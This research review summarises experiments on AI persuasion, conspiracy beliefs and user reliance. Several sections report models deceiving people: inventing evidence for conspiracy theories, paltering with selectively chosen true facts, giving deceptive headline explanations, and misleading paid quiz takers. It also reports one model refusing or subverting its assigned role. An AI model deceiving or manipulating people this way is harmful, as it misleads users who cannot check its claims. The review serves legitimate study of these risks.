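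The treatments generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so the similar results are some evidence that the treatments were about equally persuasive. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment, and on immigration it had no detectable effect on opinions. It was also the only one in which the researchers told the model not to introduce new arguments, so although it might have made people feel understood, it gave them no new information.

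Hackenburg and colleagues did find an advantage for conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Their nine-minute conversations could include many more facts than a 200-word message, while the conversations in Argyle and colleagues' experiments took a few minutes at most. This difference in length could explain the different results, though the models and topics also differed.

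Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the Facts*, tested which features a conversation needs to correct false beliefs. They assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 tried to reduce their belief in a conspiracy theory. Belief still fell when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, and when they asked people to debate it. It also fell when the model gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its answers brief. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade without counterevidence. With about 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between the versions that worked.

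The result for brief answers suggests that a few facts can be enough if they address the reason someone holds the belief. Gordon Pennycook similarly told MIT Sloan, about the team's work on conspiracy theories, that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". This relevance may also explain a result in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. People who discussed their suspicions with a model for five turns ended with conspiracy beliefs 0.38 standard deviations weaker than those of people who read a fact sheet or chatted about something irrelevant. That figure covers both comparison groups, so it doesn't show how much better the conversation worked than the fact sheet.

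### Tailoring to demographics and opinions

Answering the reasons a person gives is different from tailoring a message to a profile, such as the person's age, education and party. A profile is useful only if different people respond best to different arguments. If the same argument for a housing policy works best on both students and pensioners, giving a model the reader's age won't make its message more persuasive.

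*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is the usual evidence that personalization has a large benefit. In the experiment, 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, both human and AI, were given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

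The baseline was debates between two people who had no profile of each other. When GPT-4 had a profile of the participant, the odds that the participant ended in greater agreement with their opponent were 81% higher than in these debates (interval 26% to 161%). Without the profile, the odds were 22% higher (interval −16% to 77%), which is too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. Human opponents did no better with a profile than without one.

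Media reports and later papers can easily misread the study's best-known figure, 64.4%. It is another way of expressing the 81% increase:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

It means that GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human without one in 64.4% of the pairs where the two differed. The comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it can't measure the benefit of tailoring. For that, GPT-4 has to be compared with itself:

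1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49

The profile therefore raised the odds by an estimated 49%. The original paper reported a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if tailoring had no effect.) Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later found a calculation error and, in *Author Correction* (2026), changed the p-value to 0.07 and gave an interval from −3% to 128% for the change in odds. They now say this comparison can't establish a benefit from tailoring.

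The larger studies suggest that any benefit is small. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's first ratings and written explanations, and in some conditions also used demographic and political details in training or in choosing replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.43 points would be 0.017 standard deviations. A standard conversion turns this into an odds ratio:

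e^(0.017 × π/√3) ≈ 1.03

That is a 3% increase in the odds, well inside the corrected interval, so the two studies are compatible. The larger one gives a much more precise estimate. Tailoring may still have helped more in the debates, because the researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. The choice of argument may matter more when there is no room to try several, though nobody has tested this explanation.

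Even an "untailored" chatbot gets information about people from their replies. Experiments with conversations therefore measure only what a profile adds to that information, and may underestimate the value of adapting to the person. Experiments with single messages avoid this problem, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for tailoring there either, although their experiments could not have detected a gain as small as 0.4 points.

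### When in a conversation beliefs move

Moore and colleagues collected message-by-message ratings that show when people's views shifted during a four-turn argument with GPT-5. The group that barely changed ended about 4 points closer to the model's position on average, while the group that moved early and then partly reverted ended about 44 points closer.

This pattern makes it unlikely that every claim adds 0.30 points to a given person's rating, since the rating would then rise steadily. The first convincing argument may produce most of the change, with later ones adding little. Hackenburg and colleagues' figure describes how average effects differ between instructions, so we can't use it to predict how one more fact will affect a particular reader.

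The sample was small, and Moore and colleagues call their findings provisional. The study sorted people into two groups largely by how much their views changed overall, so it may have divided a continuous range in two. Asking for a rating after every message may also have encouraged people to stick to their earlier answers.

Moore and colleagues also had a model rate how much each message relied on logic, emotion and authority, such as citing an emergency doctor. Messages with more appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in 32 of their own conversations and in data from the GPT-4 debates. Logic had no clear relation to persuasion in either set. This is compatible with the findings on information density, because the ratings measured how prominent logic was in a message, not how many facts it contained. The analysis was correlational, so people who were harder to persuade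 may have prompted different kinds of argument.

### Whether persuasion by evidence is good news

Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that these findings are good news for human rationality because models persuade as people always have, by making arguments and citing evidence. If they instead exploited hidden psychological weaknesses, whoever controlled them might be able to make people believe almost anything. Facts persuade more than specialised psychological techniques do, and access to the reader's profile adds little. Even voters in a bitter American election listened to the other side's case and shifted their views slightly.

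Persuasion by evidence should also favour whoever has the better evidence. A false case has to compete with journalists, fact-checkers, opponents and events that contradict it. If models keep making things up, they will lose the trust that made them persuasive. Stafford compares models to books, which have been able to spread lies for centuries without giving their authors power over what everyone believes. *Just the Facts* supports the first part of his argument, because the corrective effect disappeared when the model had no counterevidence to offer.

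People may, however, be responding to the number of apparent facts, whether or not they are true. Someone in a nine-minute conversation can't realistically check 20 claims, and several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Stafford points out that inaccuracy didn't itself increase persuasion, and instructing a Llama model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. But truth has an advantage only if false claims persuade less than true ones. If both work equally well, someone with a weak case can fill the gaps with invented evidence without becoming less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no extra persuasion from inaccurate claims after adjusting for the total number of claims, which is what one would expect if readers couldn't tell the difference.

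True claims can also mislead if a model selects only those that favour one side. In the American election experiment, supporters of both candidates may have responded sensibly to new information, but which way they moved depended on the model they happened to get.

Stafford therefore makes a strong case about how models persuade, but a weaker one that people will end up believing what is true. He expects people to hear from both sides and to stop trusting models that mislead them. Both would help, but the second requires people to discover the errors and realize they came from the model, and none of these experiments gave participants much chance to do that during the conversation.

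## Whether people can tell true arguments from false ones

People who discuss a doubtful claim with a model for five to ten minutes mostly can't tell whether its arguments are true. In the main experiments on this question, models were about as effective at talking Americans into conspiracy theories as out of them. But true arguments are more likely to change a person's mind completely, and people are more willing to repeat them in public. People resist false arguments better when they already know the answer, or when the reasons plainly don't support the conclusion.

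### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

Much of this research uses a method that Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. The study had an active control. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

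According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. The study therefore showed that accurate arguments can change entrenched beliefs, but it couldn't show whether inaccurate ones would have worked as well.

In 2026, *Science* attached a warning to the study while it examined errors that the authors had reported. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The original report listed 2,190 participants. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the dataset in September 2026. It now has 2,044 participants in the main analyses and still shows a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months.

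Other evidence supports the finding. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a similar effect in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

The method also worked on new conspiracy theories, which may be harder to counter than old ones because people haven't had decades to publish rebuttals. It worked in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a second experiment of this kind, after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments included 1,514 Americans in total. The researchers instructed the model to admit when there was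 too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and it could still counter the theories.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

To find out whether true arguments have an advantage, researchers have to let a model argue both sides. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory.

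The researchers chose undecided people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways, which would have made it hard to compare the effects of arguing for and against the theories. In three of the experiments, they allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. Afterwards, a model with web search scored the accuracy of each checkable claim from 0 to 100. It also rated 91% of the theories themselves as false and 2% as true.

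The table counts a claim as false if it scored below 40. It leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly didn't follow the instruction to argue for the theories.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
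| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

With safeguards removed, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the theory or against it. The difference was 1.5 points (interval −1.0 to 4.0), which could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, standard GPT-4o gave similar results and tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, so OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no visible difference.

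None of these experiments had a control group. Random assignment makes the 25.7-point gap between the first experiment's two groups trustworthy, but dividing that gap into a rise of 13.6 and a fall of 12.1 assumes that ratings would have stayed the same without any argument. That assumption is reasonable, because earlier experiments with this method found almost no change in control groups. Still, if ratings had drifted by just 2 points on their own, the difference between the rise and the fall would change by 4.

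The averages also don't show how differently the two cases changed people's views. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false case tended to convince people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the true case convinced a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. The scale may explain part of this, because the average starting rating was 55, which left 55 points to fall and only 45 to rise.

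### Why the misleading model got better ratings

People rated the misleading model more favorably in the first two experiments. In the first, they gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theory. They also rated it higher for telling them things they hadn't heard before (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14) and for being collaborative. They rated the two models about equally unbiased.

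The choice of theories probably explains some of this. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so the model that argued for a theory was partly agreeing with them, while the other model had to tell them they were wrong. A case for a fringe theory is also likely to contain more that people haven't heard before than a case against it.

Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, even though the misleading one contained many false claims. It rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation and by 0.37 after the other. This difference is small, and in the second experiment it was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Costello and colleagues also report that people rated the debunking model higher across all four experiments combined, and they don't reconcile this with the earlier results. It is therefore safer to limit the finding to GPT-4o when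 it was allowed to invent evidence.

### How well a correction works

Before participants left the study, the researchers told them that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. Another copy of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started.

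People who had heard only the case against the theory ended even lower, 12.1 and 12.9 points below their starting ratings in the two experiments. The correction more than undid the false argument, but people who received it still ended about 6 points higher in the first experiment and 10 points higher in the second than people who had heard only the true argument.

The correction also came immediately and combined a rebuttal with a warning that the model might have lied, so the experiments can't show how well either would work alone. People misled by a chatbot in ordinary life usually get neither. Participants who had just learned that the first model was deceptive may also have felt that the researchers expected a low rating.

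### Persuasion with accurate claims only

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let standard GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 10.98 points when it argued against the theories, the side with better evidence, but raised belief by only 4.55 points when it argued for them.

These results are exploratory because the researchers didn't preregister this experiment separately. The abstract of the paper's January version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, described the first three experiments as preregistered.

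The effect shrank for two reasons. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model followed the instruction but had only 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o, which is about 7.6 points. Together these figures roughly reproduce the measured average:

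0.852 × 7.6 + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.3 points

Suppose instead that the model had failed to promote the theory just as often but had otherwise remained as persuasive as before. The average would then have been

0.852 × 11.9 + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 8.0 points

The model's failure to take the assigned side therefore explains roughly half of the fall from 11.9 to 4.55 points, and weaker arguments explain the other half. Costello and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the model's failure to take the assigned side, but the weaker arguments matter more for whether people can judge an argument. In conversations where the model would have argued either side truthfully, they found that the case for the theory was 3.1 points less persuasive than the case against it. The interval runs from 0.1 to 6.1 points, so the advantage of truth could be very small.

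Paltering means misleading people with true statements, for instance by leaving out context or putting two facts side by side so that they suggest a false conclusion. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model cited a study to claim that cultured meat would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 82–87%, but didn't mention that such cuts are not yet technically feasible.

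GPT-4o relied on this method even when it was allowed to lie, since about three quarters of its claims for the theories were not false by the researchers' measure. The quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theories by 10.7 points with safeguards removed and by 11.5 with the standard model. Checking each claim separately would not have protected the people in these conversations, because the problem was how the model selected and combined the claims.

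### Newer models and what people would post

The fourth experiment used four leading models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised and lowered belief substantially. Their effects were generally larger than GPT-4o's, and they wrote about twice as much per conversation.

Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini and Grok, yet raised belief at least as much. This is consistent with the result from political conversations that inaccuracy in itself doesn't make a model more persuasive, but it is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

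GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations when the researchers told it to argue for it, and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Participants' beliefs became more accurate because the model usually did not argue for the theory, so this result provides little evidence about how well people detect false arguments.

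Participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it, but they did not publish the posts. After people heard the case against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share a post opposing it rose by 22.2.

The case for the theory had much less effect. Willingness to share a supporting post rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from zero. Among conversations in which the model followed the researchers' instructions, the case against the theory shifted willingness to post about three times as much as the case for it.

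Beliefs had moved about equally in both directions, so a difference in belief can't explain this. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Even people whose private belief hadn't fallen became less willing to promote the theory. They may have learned of a good rebuttal and expected someone to reply with it. If people behave the same way on real platforms, a false argument could persuade many people who then don't spread it far.

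### What protects people in a quiz with money at stake

Conspiracy theories are complicated, and participants weren't paid to get them right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question, and paid people for correct answers. (Other papers often cite an earlier version under Philipp Schoenegger's name.)

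Some of the 888 quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person whom the researchers paid to be persuasive. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They warned quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Part of this gap arises because people tend to choose the right answer even when nobody is persuading them, and those who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

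It helps to compare each change with the number of answers that could have changed. People working alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong, and truthful persuasion corrected about two fifths of those:

12.2 / 29.8 = 41%

Deceptive persuasion spoiled about a fifth of the answers that would have been right:

15.1 / 70.2 = 22%

True arguments therefore seem to have an advantage over false ones, but prior knowledge could account for all of it. With two options, about half of all guesses are right. If all the wrong answers (29.8%) were guesses, about another 29.8% were lucky guesses, and people knew the remaining 40.4%. If deception worked only on the lucky guesses, it turned about half of them into wrong answers (15.1 / 29.8 = 51%). On this reading, people resisted false arguments about things they knew but had no special ability to detect other false arguments. The calculation is only illustrative,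 because people are sometimes sure of their wrong answers, especially on questions about illusions.

Quiz takers became more wary of Claude as the quiz went on. Their willingness to follow it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, with no clear decline when it argued for the right one. Liu and colleagues also found that people followed Claude's advice less often after they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. They followed it 60.5% of the time afterward, compared with 72.6% before.

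People probably learned to discount the model. Some of this drop could instead arise because people who know more are more likely to catch a false argument and less likely to need advice, but the same should be true of people talking to human persuaders, and there the figure hardly changed (60.0% to 59.1%). To learn to discount the model, people needed questions they could answer themselves, and they had ten in a row. Someone who asks a chatbot only about unfamiliar subjects has fewer chances to notice when it is wrong.

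General attitudes to AI offer less protection against false arguments. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether towards the truth or away from it. Frequent users of AI and people with more education were somewhat harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

### False explanations and faulty logic

People can sometimes judge an argument without knowing the facts by checking whether the conclusion follows from the reasons. If it does, the argument is logically valid, even if the reasons are false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether this check protects readers in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In their experiment, 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI system's verdict on each headline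 and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a much older model than the others discussed here.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Logically invalid explanations were less convincing, so readers noticed some faults.

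In one of the study's examples, GPT-3 defended the false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour for a different campaign. Even if the tour was real, it wouldn't show that anyone had announced the event, and readers can see that without looking anything up. But a more careful liar could invent a press release announcing the event. The argument would then be valid, and readers would have to check whether the press release existed.

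The study's best-known result is that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason is that people who start out roughly right have more room to move away from the truth than towards it. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by one point but down by three. The comparison measured the size of each change, so it doesn't show that people prefer false explanations to true ones.

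The researchers' labelling of their material should also be treated with some caution. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, an earlier version with 1,192 participants, included trivia as well as headlines. One of its examples labels the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone convinced by this explanation had learned something true. The published results cover only the headlines, but the researchers checked those in the same way.

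The evidence is mixed on whether careful thinkers are harder to deceive. Danry and colleagues found that cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first intuitive answer, gave no detectable protection. Yeo and colleagues tested eight deceptive strategies on 602 people and found that those who scored low on cognitive reflection were more susceptible to two of them, changing the subject and slanted framing. Eight strategies, four personal traits and two directions of argument make 64 possible combinations, so individual results like this need replication.

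They also found that people who knew little about a topic shifted their opinions especially far when a model distorted information or exploited uncertainty. This agrees with the quiz results. Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people more reliably than a general habit of careful thinking.

However, people may notice a doubtful detail in a deceptive argument and still accept the argument. Yeo and colleagues asked ten people to think aloud as they read deceptive messages. Some distrusted particular statistics but accepted the overall argument because its account of causes and effects was plausible. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but the finding suggests why letting a model invent facts may not make it much more persuasive if it can already tell a coherent story with true ones.

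People are therefore most likely to catch errors they can check from memory or by following the reasoning, such as a claim that contradicts something they know or a reason that is irrelevant to the conclusion. They are much less likely to catch an invented fact about an unfamiliar subject, because it looks the same as a true one until someone looks it up. Selective use of true facts is even harder to detect, because looking up each fact would only confirm it. Readers would need to know what the model left out, and someone arguing the other side is usually best placed to tell them.

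## How explanations, visible reasoning and stated confidence affect reliance

When people ask an AI system for help, it usually gives reasons for its answer. These reasons make people more likely to accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong. Links to sources protect people from wrong answers better than reasons do, though a flawed explanation can also protect them if they notice the flaw. When a model expresses doubt, people trust the answer less, which helps only if the doubtful answers are wrong more often. Few experiments have tested visible reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model shows before or beside its answer. In the largest one covered here, visible reasoning made people follow the AI more, even when they had important information that the AI lacked.

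### The calibration gap

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give to a question. That probability is a useful, if imperfect, guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much users' confidence in an answer differs from the model's, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

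Their main measure, expected calibration error, compares confidence with the share of answers that are right:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

To calculate calibration error, researchers sort all N answers into groups by confidence. Group m has nₘ answers, confₘ is the average confidence in them, and accₘ is the share that were right. The calibration gap is the difference between the users' calibration error and the model's.

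In an invented example from the paper, a model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, while the user puts the chance that it is right at 0.95. Suppose this happens with 100 questions and the model gets 46 of them right:

model's error = |0.46 − 0.46| = 0

users' error = |0.95 − 0.46| = 0.49

The calibration gap is then 49 percentage points. The model's probabilities match its success rate perfectly, but users can't tell this from the text.

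In the first experiment, 122 Americans read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. For all three models, the participants' calibration error was much larger than the model's. Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models had assigned the right one a higher probability 75% to 78% of the time, while participants were more confident in it only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

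The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected the accuracy they were used to would have looked overconfident, and the gap between their confidence and the models' accuracy may be smaller for everyday questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

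In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. They were more confident in the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data favoured no real difference. The extra words seem to have made answers look better supported without helping readers check them.

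### Explanations and links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans questions about little-known facts, each with two possible answers. Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

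| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. The researchers had chosen facts that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible, and people often agreed with it even without an explanation.

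Explanations also made people feel less need to ask follow-up questions, which are one of the easiest ways to expose a mistake. When Theta was wrong, 65% said they would probably ask one if it gave only its answer, compared with 28% if it added an explanation.

When a wrong answer came with sources alone, people clicked on a source in only about 28% of cases. If those cases account for the whole 10-point drop in agreement, agreement in them fell by about 36 points (10 / 0.28). A drop that large is plausible, since 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. But these sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support, so links may mislead people who don't open them.

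Whether explanations or sources help more also depends on how often the assistant is right. If p is the share of its answers that are right, the figures in the table predict that people will get this percentage of questions right:

with explanations: 78.2 × p + 17.2 × (1 − p)

with sources: 73.4 × p + 31.8 × (1 − p)

People would do equally well with explanations and with sources if the assistant were right about 75% of the time. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would get 72% right with explanations and 69% with sources. This assumes that people would agree with a more reliable assistant at the same rates, which nobody has tested. Still, an experiment in which half the answers are wrong will make explanations look worse than they would be in ordinary use of a good model.

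### When readers can check an explanation

An explanation makes an answer look better supported, but it also gives readers something to check. Suppose people accept 70% of wrong answers that come without an explanation. When there is an explanation, they accept 80% if they find no fault in it and none if they do. If readers find the fault in a share d of the explanations, they accept this share of the wrong answers:

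80% × (1 − d)

The result is below 70% only if d is more than 12.5%. Readers who know the subject, or who can see that the reasons are inconsistent, may well find more faults than that. For readers who can't find any, the explanation only increases overreliance, and a deliberately deceptive explanation is a way to exploit this.

An explanation can help people notice that an answer is wrong. Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. Kim and colleagues found that people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. The contradictions arose by chance in the models' text, so those three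 questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Each of their 800 participants read a moral judgement about a pictured situation, along with the model's reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of missing steps. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, since 16% of participants reported an error in sound reasoning.

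Missing steps were the most common fault the researchers found in reasoning from six models. They are hard to notice because there is no faulty sentence to point to. A reader may fill in the missing step without realising it, or think it too obvious to need stating.

People who missed a fault trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who reported the fault rated their trust at 1.99 on average. People may adjust their trust sensibly once they notice a problem, although those who already disagreed with the judgement may have looked harder for one. In ordinary use, people would probably notice fewer faults because nobody would ask them to look for any.

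### Detail and tone

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied how detailed an AI's response was and how confident it sounded. They had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read a response, and then rate the same statements again. Participants couldn't choose 50, so they had to take a side in every rating.

A belief switch is when a person changes sides. A belief shift is how far their rating moves towards the AI's position. Moore and colleagues also measured a single person's change this way. If the AI supports a claim and someone's rating rises from 20 to 40, their belief has shifted by 20 points but hasn't switched, because they still lean against the claim. A rise from 40 to 60 is also a 20-point shift, but it is a switch too, because the person now leans towards the claim.

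The sparse responses contained one source and one fact, and the detailed ones contained at least two of each, plus statistics. Low-confidence responses contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence ones contained words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones contained neither. The table compares three kinds of response with sparse, low-confidence ones.

| Change to the response | Odds of a belief switch | Belief shift |
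|---|---|---|
| More detail | 2.4 times as high | 3.7 points more |
| Medium confidence | 2.1 times as high | 5.8 points more |
| High confidence | No clear difference | 3.4 points more |

The effect of detail resembles that of information density in political conversations, though this study can't show whether the facts, the statistics or the sources mattered most. Sounding too confident may make a response less persuasive, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but the comparisons in the table are with low confidence, so they don't show that high confidence works less well than medium.

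The study also can't measure overreliance on false information, because the AI's factual answers were always right. People's accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63% to 80% after they read those answers. People misread which side the AI had taken about 10% of the time, which helps explain why ratings moved away from the AI's position in 19% of cases.

An assistant can reduce people's reliance on its answers by expressing doubt. According to Wu and colleagues, Kim's team found in an earlier experiment (2024) that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to follow wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that similar phrases lowered people's confidence in answers from all three models. But an assistant that sounds unsure about everything would also make people less likely to follow its right answers, so the doubt it expresses has to match its chance of being wrong.

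Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched the probability it assigned to its answer. They kept only the cases in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. In these cases the calibration gap was smaller, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They calculated this from existing data and did not test people with an assistant that expressed doubt accurately.

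Even so, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across those experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they chose the right one 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who can't find a better one, though it might prompt them to look the answer up or ask an expert, which the experiments didn't test.

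Tone may also affect how carefully people read. In the study by Park and colleagues, 40.5% of participants reported an error when the reasoning sounded confident, compared with 47.0% when it sounded neutral and 50.4% when it sounded hesitant. Their trust in the system hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown this effect. But these averages appear to include reasoning that contained no error, so the confident tone may have lowered the figure partly by leading fewer people to report errors that weren't there.

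### Visible reasoning

Visible reasoning could make people more critical of an answer, since it may contain hesitation and changes of direction. It could also make them more trusting, by making the answer look carefully considered.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made a first decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision. A hidden formula determined who should be hired, weighting education at 1, experience at 1.2 and personality fit at 1.5.

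For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had only the education and experience ratings. For the next 20, the participants also had the personality fit rating, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. One group saw a short version of the AI's reasoning, another saw a long version, and the third saw only a message that the AI was thinking.

In the second half, people agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions without reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the long one. With reasoning, about one more decision in 25 matched the AI's recommendation, even though participants knew the AI lacked the most important rating. They had made their own decision before they saw the recommendation, so they weren't simply using it as a starting point.

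The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning, but by only 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning stops people from making full use of what they know. But reasoning had slightly improved people's accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was sensible, so part of the difference may be due to these groups starting from a higher level. The evidence that reasoning increased agreement with the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made final decisions worse.

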